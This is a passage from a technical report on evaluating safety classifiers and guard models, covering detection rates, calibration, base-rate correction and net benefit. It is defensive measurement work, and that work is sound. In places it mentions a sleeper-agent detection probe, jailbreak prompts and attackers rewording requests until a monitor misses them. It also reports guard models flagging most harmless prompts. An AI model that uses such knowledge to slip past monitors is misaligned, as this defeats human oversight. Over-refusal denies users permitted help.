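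The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is useful to a developer who has set a limit on false positives, but only if it is measured at that limit. Anthropic's two-stage system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal in its trial. A developer aiming for a similar refusal rate needs to know the detection rate at a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, and can't infer it from the detection rate at 1%, because detection can fall sharply in between. The sleeper-agent probe detected 89.5% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate but only 25.6% at 0.1%. A full ROC curve on logarithmic axes is more useful here than any single figure, if the test set has enough harmless cases to measure very low false-positive rates reliably.

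### Proper measures

Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 performance measures against two requirements. The first is that a measure should be proper, meaning that no model can be expected to score better than one that states the correct probabilities. A proper measure is strictly proper if every model with wrong probabilities is expected to score worse, and semi-proper if some can tie. The second requirement is that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh errors by their actual consequences, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both requirements, and F1 is the only one that meets neither.

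An improper measure such as accuracy can favor the worse detector, even on a single request. Suppose the request has a 30% chance of being harmful, and a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, so the developer wants an alarm on anything above 10%. A detector that correctly outputs 30% raises an alarm and has a 30% chance of being right, while one that wrongly outputs 5% raises no alarm and has a 70% chance of being right. The second detector has the higher expected accuracy, but its expected loss is equivalent to 2.7 false alarms (0.3 × 9), compared with 0.7 for the first.

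Van Calster and colleagues found the same thing in 2,000 simulated datasets where they knew everyone's true risk. With the cut-off at 10%, the true model had an accuracy of 0.408. A distorted model that divided every risk below 50% by ten and pushed higher risks towards 100% had an accuracy of 0.737, because it flagged nobody with a true risk below 50%. Its net benefit, which subtracts false alarms, weighted by their harm, from catches, was 0.096, compared with 0.231 for the true model. None of the ten distorted models had a higher net benefit than the true one, though one tied with it.

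Data from real patients showed a similar result. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had understated the risk of cancer in the validation data. After the researchers corrected its probabilities, accuracy at the 10% cut-off fell from 0.794 to 0.691 and F1 fell from 0.818 to 0.756, so a team using either measure to judge the correction would have rejected it. Net benefit stayed almost the same (0.443 and 0.444).

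This criticism is strongest when costs fix the cut-off in advance. If a developer instead searches for the cut-off with the best F1, distorting the scores makes no difference as long as the cases stay in the same order. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate also depends only on that order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Carlini and colleagues used to design their attack, ranking cases by their true probability gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-positive rate. The measure is therefore semi-proper, and the only argument against it concerns costs.

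### Accuracy, the Youden index and F1

Accuracy, the Youden index and F1 each combine the errors at one cut-off into a single number. The Youden index is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

For detector A on the million exchanges, they disagree about which cut-off is best.

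| False-positive rate | Accuracy | Youden index | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.84% | 0.399 | 0.333 |
| 1% | 98.97% | 0.690 | 0.120 |
| 10% | 90.01% | 0.880 | 0.019 |

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. At a base rate of 0.1%, never raising an alarm is right 99.9% of the time, so no version of A is worth using if judged by accuracy. Accuracy is semi-proper only if the cut-off on the stated probability is 50%, and that cut-off is right only when both errors are equally bad.

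Maximising the Youden index treats a miss as $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as bad as a false alarm. With 0.1% of exchanges harmful, that is 999 times as bad, so the index is highest at A's loosest cut-off, despite its 99,900 false alarms. If 10% were harmful, it would be nine times as bad. The weights come from the base rate rather than from a judgement of how much harm a miss would do. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of negative cases that are not flagged, always ranks cut-offs in the same order and has the same weights.

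F1 has the opposite bias here. Lowering the cut-off raises F1 only if the share of true alarms among the new ones is more than half of the current F1. At A's strictest cut-off, F1 is 0.333, so at least one new alarm in six must be true, which allows at most five false alarms per catch. At the same false-positive rate, B has an F1 of 0.491, which allows at most about three. The limit therefore depends on the detector, the same fault that Hand found in AUROC, and five false alarms is very few to allow for catching a weapons request. Van Calster and colleagues also object that F1 ignores true negatives and changes if the class labels are swapped.

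### Two other areas under a curve

Some researchers recommend AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, when positive cases are rare, because they think AUROC then makes detectors look too good. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUPRC is usually lower because it measures something else. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on any test set, but its AUPRC equals the share of harmful cases, so AUPRC values aren't comparable between test sets where that share differs. AUPRC averages precision over all detection rates, weighting each equally, and doesn't account for how much harm a false alarm does. It is semi-proper, but Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because leaving out true negatives mixes a judgement about usefulness into a measure of ranking.

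They limit this advice to tasks where true negatives are well defined, which excludes, for example, finding lesions in a scan. A monitor that marks suspicious passages in a long transcript might be a similar exception, since the number of unmarked passages depends on how one divides the text. The advice does apply to a detector that scores whole exchanges.

Partial AUROC measures the area under only the part of the ROC curve where the user considers the false-positive rate tolerable. Dividing the area below a false-positive rate of 1% by the width of that range gives an average detection rate of 51.5% for A and 66.3% for B. This corrects AUROC's ranking of A above B, but it weights all false-positive rates up to 1% equally and ignores higher ones. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis for this in decision theory, because the tolerable rate itself depends on the base rate and on how many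 cases the detector catches. They add that partial AUROC, unlike AUROC, can't be read simply as the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. Averaging over this range is defensible if a developer's limit on false positives could lie anywhere up to 1%, but not if a researcher chose 1% out of habit.

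## Calibration: when a score can be read as a probability

AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate depend only on how a detector orders cases. But many detectors output a number between 0 and 1, and people use it as a probability. A developer may decide to block anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, or a reviewer may assume that nine in ten transcripts with a score of 0.9 are harmful. These uses are sound only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the observed frequency of harm. For example, about one in ten of the exchanges it scores at 10% should be harmful.

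### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. Mean calibration, or calibration-in-the-large, requires only that the average stated probability equal the base rate. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of positive cases divided by the sum of the stated probabilities. In the validation data for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, 434 tumours were malignant, but the probabilities added up to only about 353, for a ratio of 1.23. The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error in log-odds. With $p$ for the stated probability and $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, one fits

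$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{positive}) = a + \text{logit}(p),$$

and the intercept $a$ is zero if the probabilities are right on average. For ADNEX it was 0.81, so the real odds of cancer were about 2.2 times the stated odds.

Weak calibration also requires the probabilities to have the right spread. The fitted equation becomes $\text{logit}\,P(\text{positive}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$, and the calibration slope $b$ should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of zero, a stated 99% corresponds to an actual probability of 91%, and a stated 1% to 9%. A slope near 1 does not guarantee calibration. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, but its probabilities were too low. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 papers using the slope interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

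Moderate calibration requires that, for every $x$, a share $x$ of the cases given a probability of $x$ be positive. Researchers check this with a calibration plot, which shows the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated detector's curve follows the diagonal. ADNEX's curve lay almost entirely above it, so the model underestimated the risk at nearly every level.

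Strong calibration requires the score to match the observed rate of harm for every combination of inputs. Suppose a detector gives a score of 20% to both chemistry homework and disguised weapons requests. The two are equally common, but 1% of the homework and 39% of the disguised requests are harmful. The score is right on average, so the detector can pass the test for moderate calibration, but it is badly wrong about both groups. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration practically unachievable. A developer can still draw separate calibration plots for important groups, such as different languages or customers.

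### Expected calibration error

Studies of safety classifiers often reduce calibration to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $n$ cases into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{average stated probability}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin $m$. Many studies apply this to the detector's confidence in its verdict, whether "safe" or "unsafe", and compare that confidence with the share of verdicts that were right.

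Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose 100 exchanges score 0.6 and 50 of them are harmful, while another 100 score 0.8 and 90 are harmful. If one bin holds all 200, the average score and the fraction that are harmful are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero, but it rises to 0.1 if each group has its own bin. ECE also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, which a calibration plot would.

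A low ECE means very little when harm is rare. If 0.1% of exchanges are harmful, a detector that gives every exchange a probability of zero has an ECE of 0.1%, and one that gives every exchange the base rate has an ECE of zero. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls the second a "climatological forecast", after the forecaster who predicts the average chance of rain every day. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, with an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives harmful and harmless exchanges the same score.

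The opposite failure, good ranking with poor calibration, is common among guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked cases best, with the highest average AUPRC, but its average ECE was 13.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, it had an AUPRC of 0.898 and an ECE of 12.0%. ShieldGemma 27B had a much lower AUPRC on the same prompts, 0.637, but an ECE of only 4.2%.

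### The base-rate correction

Safety detectors are especially likely to fail at calibration-in-the-large, because developers often train and test them on data with a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic. Lek and colleagues trained their guard, LLaDA-Guard, on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and its formula for the probability of harm assumes that both are equally common. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark for content moderators, balances its test cases so that a model can't do well by flagging everything. That is a good reason to balance a test set, but probabilities based on balanced data aren't accurate for traffic in which one exchange in a thousand is harmful.

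Suppose a detector is well calibrated on data in which half the exchanges are harmful, and it gives harmful exchanges an average score of 95% and harmless ones 5%. With the same averages on a million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful, its scores add up to 50,900. The observed-to-expected ratio is 1,000/50,900, or about 0.02, so the detector overestimates the number of harmful exchanges by a factor of about fifty.

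A simple correction follows from Bayes' theorem, which splits the odds that an exchange $x$ is harmful into a likelihood ratio and the odds of the base rate $\pi$:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{harmful})}{P(x\mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The likelihood ratio depends only on what harmful and harmless exchanges look like. If the base rate changes from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ and nothing else does, the likelihood ratio stays the same. Dividing out the old base-rate odds and multiplying by the new ones gives

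$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

If a classifier is calibrated on data that is half harmful, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an exchange is harmful are 9 to 1. The base-rate odds in that data are 1. If only 0.1% of exchanges are harmful, the base-rate odds are 1/999, so the odds for the same score fall to 9/999, a probability of about 0.9%.

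| Score learned on half-harmful data | Probability at a 10% base rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

The correction keeps every exchange in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but a cut-off chosen as a probability has to move. A developer who wants an alarm on any exchange with more than a 10% chance of harm would need a cut-off of 0.991 on the original score. In log-odds, the correction subtracts the same amount from every score, here 6.9, so it changes the calibration intercept but not the slope.

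Other fields have long used this method. *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008) trained a quasar classifier on roughly equal classes, then corrected its probabilities because quasars are very rare among the objects to be searched. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes an alternative from speaker verification, where developers usually don't know the eventual base rate and so train the system to output the likelihood ratio. A company that sells a misuse detector to many customers could do the same, and each customer could multiply that ratio by its own base-rate odds. The same paper also warns that if a developer weights the classes differently in training, those weights, not the number of examples, determine the old base rate.

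### When more than the base rate changes

The correction assumes that harmful exchanges in real traffic resemble the harmful ones in the training data, and that harmless exchanges resemble the harmless ones. Flores, Smith and colleagues think this is reasonable in many clinical settings, where symptoms reflect a disease that is more common in some populations than in others. The assumption can fail for a safety classifier, because a person seeking help with a weapon may keep rewriting the request until the classifier misses it.

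Suppose that on the original balanced data, 1% of harmful exchanges and 9% of harmless ones score about 0.1. Correcting for a base rate of 0.1% gives an exchange with that score a 0.011% chance of being harmful. If attackers learn to disguise their requests so that 30% of harmful exchanges score about 0.1, the real chance is 0.33%, thirty times higher. The correction can't account for this because it uses the likelihood ratio from the old data.

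Harmless traffic can differ from the test data as well. Researchers often include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, whereas most real users ask for things like recipes and help with emails. If 9% of harmful and 1% of harmless test exchanges score about 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 9. If only 0.1% of real harmless exchanges score about 0.9, the ratio is 90, and that score means an 8.3% chance of harm. The corrected probability of 0.9% is then too low, which could lead a developer to ignore alarms worth checking.

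Guard models' calibration changes with their inputs. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested guard models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on these prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. With that F1, at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the ECE. The rest must come from underconfidence, as one would expect if the attacks lowered WildGuard's scores but it still flagged most of the prompts.

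Changing the monitored model can have a similar effect. When WildGuard classified responses to jailbreak attempts, its ECE ranged from 9.2% for Qwen's responses to 37.3% for Koala's, though some of the response sets were small. The wording of the detector's instructions can also change how often it flags prompts. With Hu's standard prompt, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution. It flagged 33% after Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag".

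### Estimating the base rate from an audit

The correction also requires the new base rate. The most direct way to estimate it is to have people label every exchange in a random sample of traffic, chosen regardless of the detector's scores. If $k$ of $n$ exchanges are harmful, the estimate is $k/n$. For rare harm, the 95% margin of error as a fraction of the estimate is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$, so precision depends on how many harmful exchanges the sample contains. A 20% margin requires about 96 of them.

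| Base rate | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one harmful exchange | Sample for an estimate within 50% | Sample for an estimate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 154,000 | 960,000 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, an audit of 1,000 exchanges has a 37% chance of finding no harm. Finding none in $n$ exchanges only shows, with 95% confidence, that the base rate is below about $3/n$, or 0.3% for this audit. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless exchange in a thousand as harmful, the estimated base rate doubles to 0.2%, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. Labeling errors are a more serious problem for deception, where the right label is often in doubt.

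A developer can reduce the work by sampling high-scoring exchanges more heavily. At its loosest cut-off, detector A flags 100,880 of the million exchanges, 980 of which are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 flagged exchanges would contain about 97 harmful ones, enough to estimate the harmful share of flagged exchanges to within 20%. But the developer must also sample the unflagged exchanges. Even if a sample of 10,000 contained no harmful ones, up to about 270 of the 899,120 unflagged exchanges could still be harmful.

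Some methods need no labels from the new traffic. The simplest starts from the share of exchanges that raise an alarm and solves for the base rate:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reports that several methods for estimating the base rate without labels work well if only the base rate has changed. When harm is this rare, however, a labelled audit is much safer, because the formula above is extremely sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. At its middle cut-off, detector A flags 1.069% of traffic, and the correct false-positive rate of 1% gives the true base rate of 0.1%. If the developer assumes a false-positive rate of 0.9% instead, the estimate is 0.24%, and at 1.1% the estimate is negative. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*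 (2017) tests such estimates with classes that make up 1% to 99% of cases, so even its rarest class is ten times as common as harm is here.

### How well calibrated guard models are

Hu's benchmark draws about 200 cases from each of seven safety datasets, and every model must either flag a case or let it pass. The six general-purpose language models made very different errors, but all were overconfident. On average, they had 94% confidence in their verdicts, and 74% of those verdicts were right.

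| Model | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% |

OLMo had almost the lowest ECE of the six, although it missed more than half of the harmful cases. Llama had an ECE of 3.0% on harmful cases and 73.0% on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence. Bins of equal width and bins of equal size gave nearly the same results, so the choice of bins doesn't explain the differences.

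Hu then applied temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds score by a constant $T$ chosen to fit labelled data. The best constants ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. At $T=9$, a stated 99% becomes 62%. Scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. However, temperature scaling corrects only the slope and can't shift the intercept. A score of 50% stays at 50%, so scaling can't correct Llama's tendency to flag harmless cases or adjust a model to a lower base rate. Hu's conclusion that a developer can get calibrated cut-offs by fitting one temperature on a validation set is therefore too optimistic for most deployments.

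Temperature scaling also helps much less when the labelled data come from elsewhere. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the pooled cases and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets, fitting the temperature on XSTest and applying it to the other datasets. For response classification, this lowered the average ECE of eight guards by only 0.5 to 3.3 points and raised it from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard. The two studies tested different kinds of models, but their results suggest that a developer needs labelled cases from the traffic the detector will be used on.

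The four dedicated guards in Hu's benchmark had lower ECEs than the average general-purpose model (7.6% to 17.8%, against 20.5%) and flagged fewer harmless cases. But ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful cases. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%. It compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain the text, instead of predicting a verdict directly. On a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, though, its ECE was 15.1%, twice that of Llama Guard 3 or 4. Real traffic is mostly harmless, so that result may matter more to a developer than its average ECE.

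Hu also calculated which of the six general-purpose models would do the least damage at base rates from 1% to 50%, if a miss is as bad as one, five or ten false alarms. OLMo was best in five of the fifteen combinations, all with a base rate of 10% or less, but never flagging anything would have done less damage in all five. At a base rate of 1%, with a miss as bad as ten false alarms, OLMo's errors are as bad as 151 false alarms per 1,000 cases, compared with 100 for never flagging anything.

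### What miscalibration costs

A developer who acts on wrong probabilities may get more or fewer false alarms per catch than intended. One who accepts up to nine false alarms per catch should act on any exchange with at least a 10% chance of being harmful. If the developer applies that 10% cut-off to scores from a classifier trained on half-harmful data, but only 0.1% of real exchanges are harmful, the exchanges just above the cut-off will include 8,991 harmless ones for every harmful one.

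Errors of a few percentage points are harder to deal with because the user may not know their direction. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a treatment threshold of 5%, at which one catch is worth 19 false alarms, and a patient with a stated risk of 4%. If the probabilities are right, the patient should go untreated. But if they could be off by up to ten points, the real risk could be anywhere from 0% to 14%. For 1,000 such patients, treating no one could be worse than treating everyone by the equivalent of 1,800 false alarms, while treating everyone could be worse by at most 1,000. The difference arises because risk can't be below zero, so the real risk could be ten points above the stated 4% but only four points below it. Rothblum and Yona therefore propose choosing the threshold that minimizes the worst possible loss, which in cases like this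 is below 5%.

This kind of hedging is useful when errors are small. If errors can reach ten points, even a stated risk of zero leaves the decision unclear, and a cautious user would end up acting on everyone. Guard models normally have average calibration errors of about that size, so their users would do better to measure the error on their own traffic and correct it.

Miscalibration can do little or no harm to decisions. Flores, Smith and colleagues point out that a user with one fixed threshold needs to know only which side of it each case is on. If that user acts above 10%, a detector can assign 60% to exchanges whose real chance of harm is 90% without changing the decision. Correcting ADNEX's probabilities barely changed its net benefit at a 10% threshold. Calibration matters over a wider range if the base rate or the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms may change, or if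 users with different thresholds rely on the same scores.

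## Threshold probability and net benefit

In earlier examples, a 10% threshold meant accepting up to nine false alarms per catch. This ratio comes from comparing the expected result of acting on a case with the expected result of leaving it alone.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a case has a chance $p$ of being positive, and write $U$ for how good each of the four outcomes is. The expected values are

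$$\text{acting: } p\,U_{TP} + (1-p)\,U_{FP}, \qquad \text{not acting: } p\,U_{FN} + (1-p)\,U_{TN}.$$

On a positive case, acting gains $b = U_{TP} - U_{FN}$, the benefit of a true alarm. On a negative case, it loses $h = U_{TN} - U_{FP}$, the harm of a false alarm. Acting is better when $p\,b > (1-p)\,h$, or

$$p > \frac{h}{h+b} = p_t.$$

This $p_t$ is the threshold probability. Its odds, $p_t/(1-p_t)$, equal $h/b$, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of $h$ to $b$. The threshold is 10% if one catch is worth nine false alarms, 1% if it is worth 99, and 0.1% if it is worth 999. The benefit of a true alarm is also the harm of a miss, since both are the difference in value between catching a positive case and letting it through.

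The threshold depends on what the system does when the classifier flags an exchange. Suppose a missed harmful exchange is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals. The system should then refuse when the chance of harm is above about 1%. If it suspends the user's account instead, and a wrongful suspension is as bad as 50 wrongful refusals, the threshold rises to about 33%.

The threshold also depends on how well the action works. If two thirds of the refused users get the same answer elsewhere, refusal prevents only a third of the harm, and the 1% threshold rises to about 3%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) includes this effect in the medical version. In its formula, a treatment that halves the risk of a bad outcome has twice the threshold of an equally harmful treatment that eliminates the risk.

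Charles Sanders Peirce published the calculation underlying net benefit in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884). *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) describes his "utility of the method" as the share of true positives times the profit from each, minus the share of false positives times the loss from each. Peirce also devised the index now named after Youden, which does not include these profits and losses.

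The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced the threshold to medicine in the 1970s. Their paper *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended it to cases where a doctor can order another test before deciding whether to treat. These cases have two thresholds. Testing is worthwhile between the two, and above the higher one the doctor should treat without testing.

The same choice arises in a two-stage misuse detector. Suppose catching one harmful exchange is worth wrongly refusing nine harmless ones, and a second classifier with negligible running cost catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 5% of harmless ones. The system should let an exchange pass if its chance of harm is below about 0.6%, refuse it outright if the chance is above about 51%, and run the second classifier in between.

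Elkan stated the same rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which is to pick the prediction with the lowest expected cost. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin used the threshold to evaluate models. Their threshold determines both which patients are classified as positive and how much weight false positives get.

### The net benefit formula

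With $N$ cases in total, net benefit is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The same quantity in terms of rates, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives it, is

$$\text{net benefit} = \pi \times \text{detection rate} - (1-\pi)\times\text{false-positive rate}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

This second form is more useful for safety classifiers because a developer can measure the two rates on a balanced test set and then substitute the base rate $\pi$ of real traffic.

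Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer, who has to convert euros into dollars before subtracting costs from income. Their medical example has 100 men with raised levels of a prostate protein, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. A new blood marker flags 72 men, including 22 of the 25. If a urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer, the threshold is 10%, and the marker's net benefit is 22 − 50/9, or 16.4 per 100 men. That is as good as finding 16.4 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man has a slightly higher net benefit of 25 − 75/9, or 16.7. The marker avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies but misses three cancers, and this urologist would want at least 27 avoided to accept that many misses.

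A detector therefore has to beat two policies that need no detector. Acting on no case has a net benefit of zero. Acting on every case has a net benefit of

$$\pi - (1-\pi)\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

which is positive only if the threshold is below the base rate. A perfect detector has a net benefit of $\pi$, the highest possible value.

The formula has no term for missed cases, but each one lowers net benefit by reducing the number of true positives. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals the base rate minus the ratio of expected loss to the harm of a miss. For a given base rate and threshold, net benefit therefore ranks detectors in the same order as the expected loss used earlier to compare A and B.

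### Net benefit for detectors A and B

The next table gives net benefit per million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, with each detector at whichever of its three cut-offs does best.

| Threshold probability | One catch is worth | A | B | Acting on every exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 false alarms | 289 | 539 | −110,000 |
| 1% | 99 false alarms | 599 | 649 | −9,091 |
| 0.1% | 999 false alarms | 880 | 750 | 0 |

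At a 10% threshold, A does best at its strictest cut-off, where it catches 400 harmful exchanges and raises 999 false alarms, for a net benefit of 400 − 999/9, or 289. B catches 250 more harmful exchanges with the same number of false alarms. Both detectors do best at the middle cut-off for a 1% threshold and at the loosest for a 0.1% threshold. Despite its lower AUROC, B has the higher net benefit at thresholds above roughly 0.26%, which is equivalent to the same limit of 391 false alarms per catch as before.

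A badly chosen cut-off can make a good detector worse than no detector. If the threshold probability is 10% but the developer runs A at its middle cut-off, A catches 700 harmful exchanges instead of 400, but it also flags 9,990 harmless ones. Its net benefit is then 700 − 9,990/9 = −410, compared with 0 for using no detector.

Dividing net benefit by the base rate gives standardised net benefit, which is 1 for a perfect detector. At a 10% threshold it is 0.29 for A and 0.54 for B. Van Calster and colleagues report that data scientists and clinicians may find this version convenient for comparing populations, while decision scientists object that it hides how common the condition is. For example, if harm were ten times rarer, B's best net benefit at a 1% threshold would fall from 649 to 55 per million, but its standardised net benefit would fall only from 0.65 to 0.55. A company deciding whether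 to pay for B needs the unstandardised figure.

Running a detector also has a downside, even when it raises no alarm. Vickers and colleagues account for this by asking for the most tests a doctor would do to find one case if the test were perfect. If a doctor would order at most 30 MRI scans to find one high-grade cancer, they subtract 1/30 from the net benefit of any model that needs a scan.

The computing cost of running a classifier matters more when harm is rare. At a 10% threshold, B's 539 net catches per million exchanges equal one per 1,855. B is worth running only if the developer would be willing to screen at least that many exchanges to catch one harmful one with no false alarms. If B uses more computing than A, its lead of 250 net catches per million justifies the extra computing only if one more net catch is worth that extra computing on 4,000 exchanges.

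### The ovarian tumour model

ADNEX shows how the calculation works on real patients. Its developers built the model on data from 5,909 people, and a later study tested it on 894 women. At the usual 10% threshold it flagged 414 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, which gives

$$\frac{414}{894} - \frac{164}{894}\times\frac{1}{9} = 0.443.$$

Nearly half of the women had cancer, so the stronger default policy is advanced surgery for everyone, with a net benefit of 0.428. ADNEX's advantage over that policy is equivalent to detecting about 13 more cancers among the 894 women without adding any unnecessary operations. ADNEX spares 296 women with benign tumours from advanced surgery but misses 20 cancers. Each missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 116 of them. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX also beat both default policies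 at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians had considered reasonable.

Their correction of the probabilities, which refitted the intercept and slope, changed some measures much more than others.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
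| Detection rate at 10% | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| False-positive rate at 10% | 35.7% | 58.5% |
| Precision at 10% | 71.6% | 61.4% |
| Youden index at 10% | 0.597 | 0.399 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Because the original probabilities were too low, the correction moved more women above 10%. Based on the published rates, it added about 13 true positives and 105 false positives, or roughly eight false positives per extra cancer found. A doctor who accepts up to nine false positives per extra cancer found should slightly prefer the corrected model. Accuracy fell so far because the same change counts as 13 more correct classifications and 105 more errors.

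Net benefit normally uses the threshold probability as the cut-off, so it penalises a model whose probabilities are wrong near that point. Expected cost, a related measure, can instead be calculated at whichever cut-off works best. When a miss was treated as nine times as bad as a false positive, the best cut-off was 6% for the original probabilities and 15% for the corrected ones. Both cut-offs selected the same women, so the expected cost was identical. The comparison of A and B also uses the best cut-off for each, because their scores need not be probabilities.

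### Whether anyone can state the costs

One objection is that nobody knows $h$ and $b$. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of radiotherapy for breast cancer, acknowledges that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

Proponents of decision curve analysis usually argue that it needs only the ratio of the harm of a missed case to the harm of a false alarm, which people reveal when they make decisions. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not at a lower one. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A 50% threshold would mean he considered the two equally bad, and few men would wait for a risk that high.

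A urologist in the 2016 article uses similar reasoning to set a range. He puts the lowest sensible threshold for high-grade cancer at 5%, because about 5% of all 70-year-olds have the disease and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. He puts the upper end at 20%, because he can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a higher risk. A developer could ask, for example, whether it would refuse 20 harmless chemistry students, or 2,000, to stop one person seeking a weapon.

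Any cut-off, including the false-positive limits discussed earlier, implies some ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if no one answers these questions. When Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests that were probably benign, it was treating a miss as worse than a false alarm, though it published no figure. Vickers and colleagues add that a predicted risk is of no use to doctors who have no idea what risk would justify acting.

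These replies show that a ratio exists, but not that the ratio a person names is a good one. Urologists see what happens to patients whose cancers they find late, but a developer rarely learns what happened after its classifier missed a harmful request, so the developer's ratio is closer to a guess.

People also don't always act on the ratios they state. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have made little use of the threshold model, partly because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from those they use in practice. Vickers and colleagues accept that an anxious doctor may order a biopsy despite a low predicted risk, and they suggest studying what doctors do with a model. This is a smaller problem for a classifier that blocks requests automatically, but it applies fully to people reviewing flagged transcripts.

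### Disagreement about the ratio

Rousson and Zumbrunn describe the ratio as subjective and expect it to vary between clinicians and between patients. Defenders of net benefit respond by calculating it across a range of thresholds, as the next section describes. If one option is best throughout the range, the disagreement doesn't affect which option to choose. Someone who thinks a catch is worth nine false alarms and someone who thinks it is worth 99 should both prefer B to A, although the first would set B's cut-off to give a 0.1% false-positive rate and the second would set it to give 1%.

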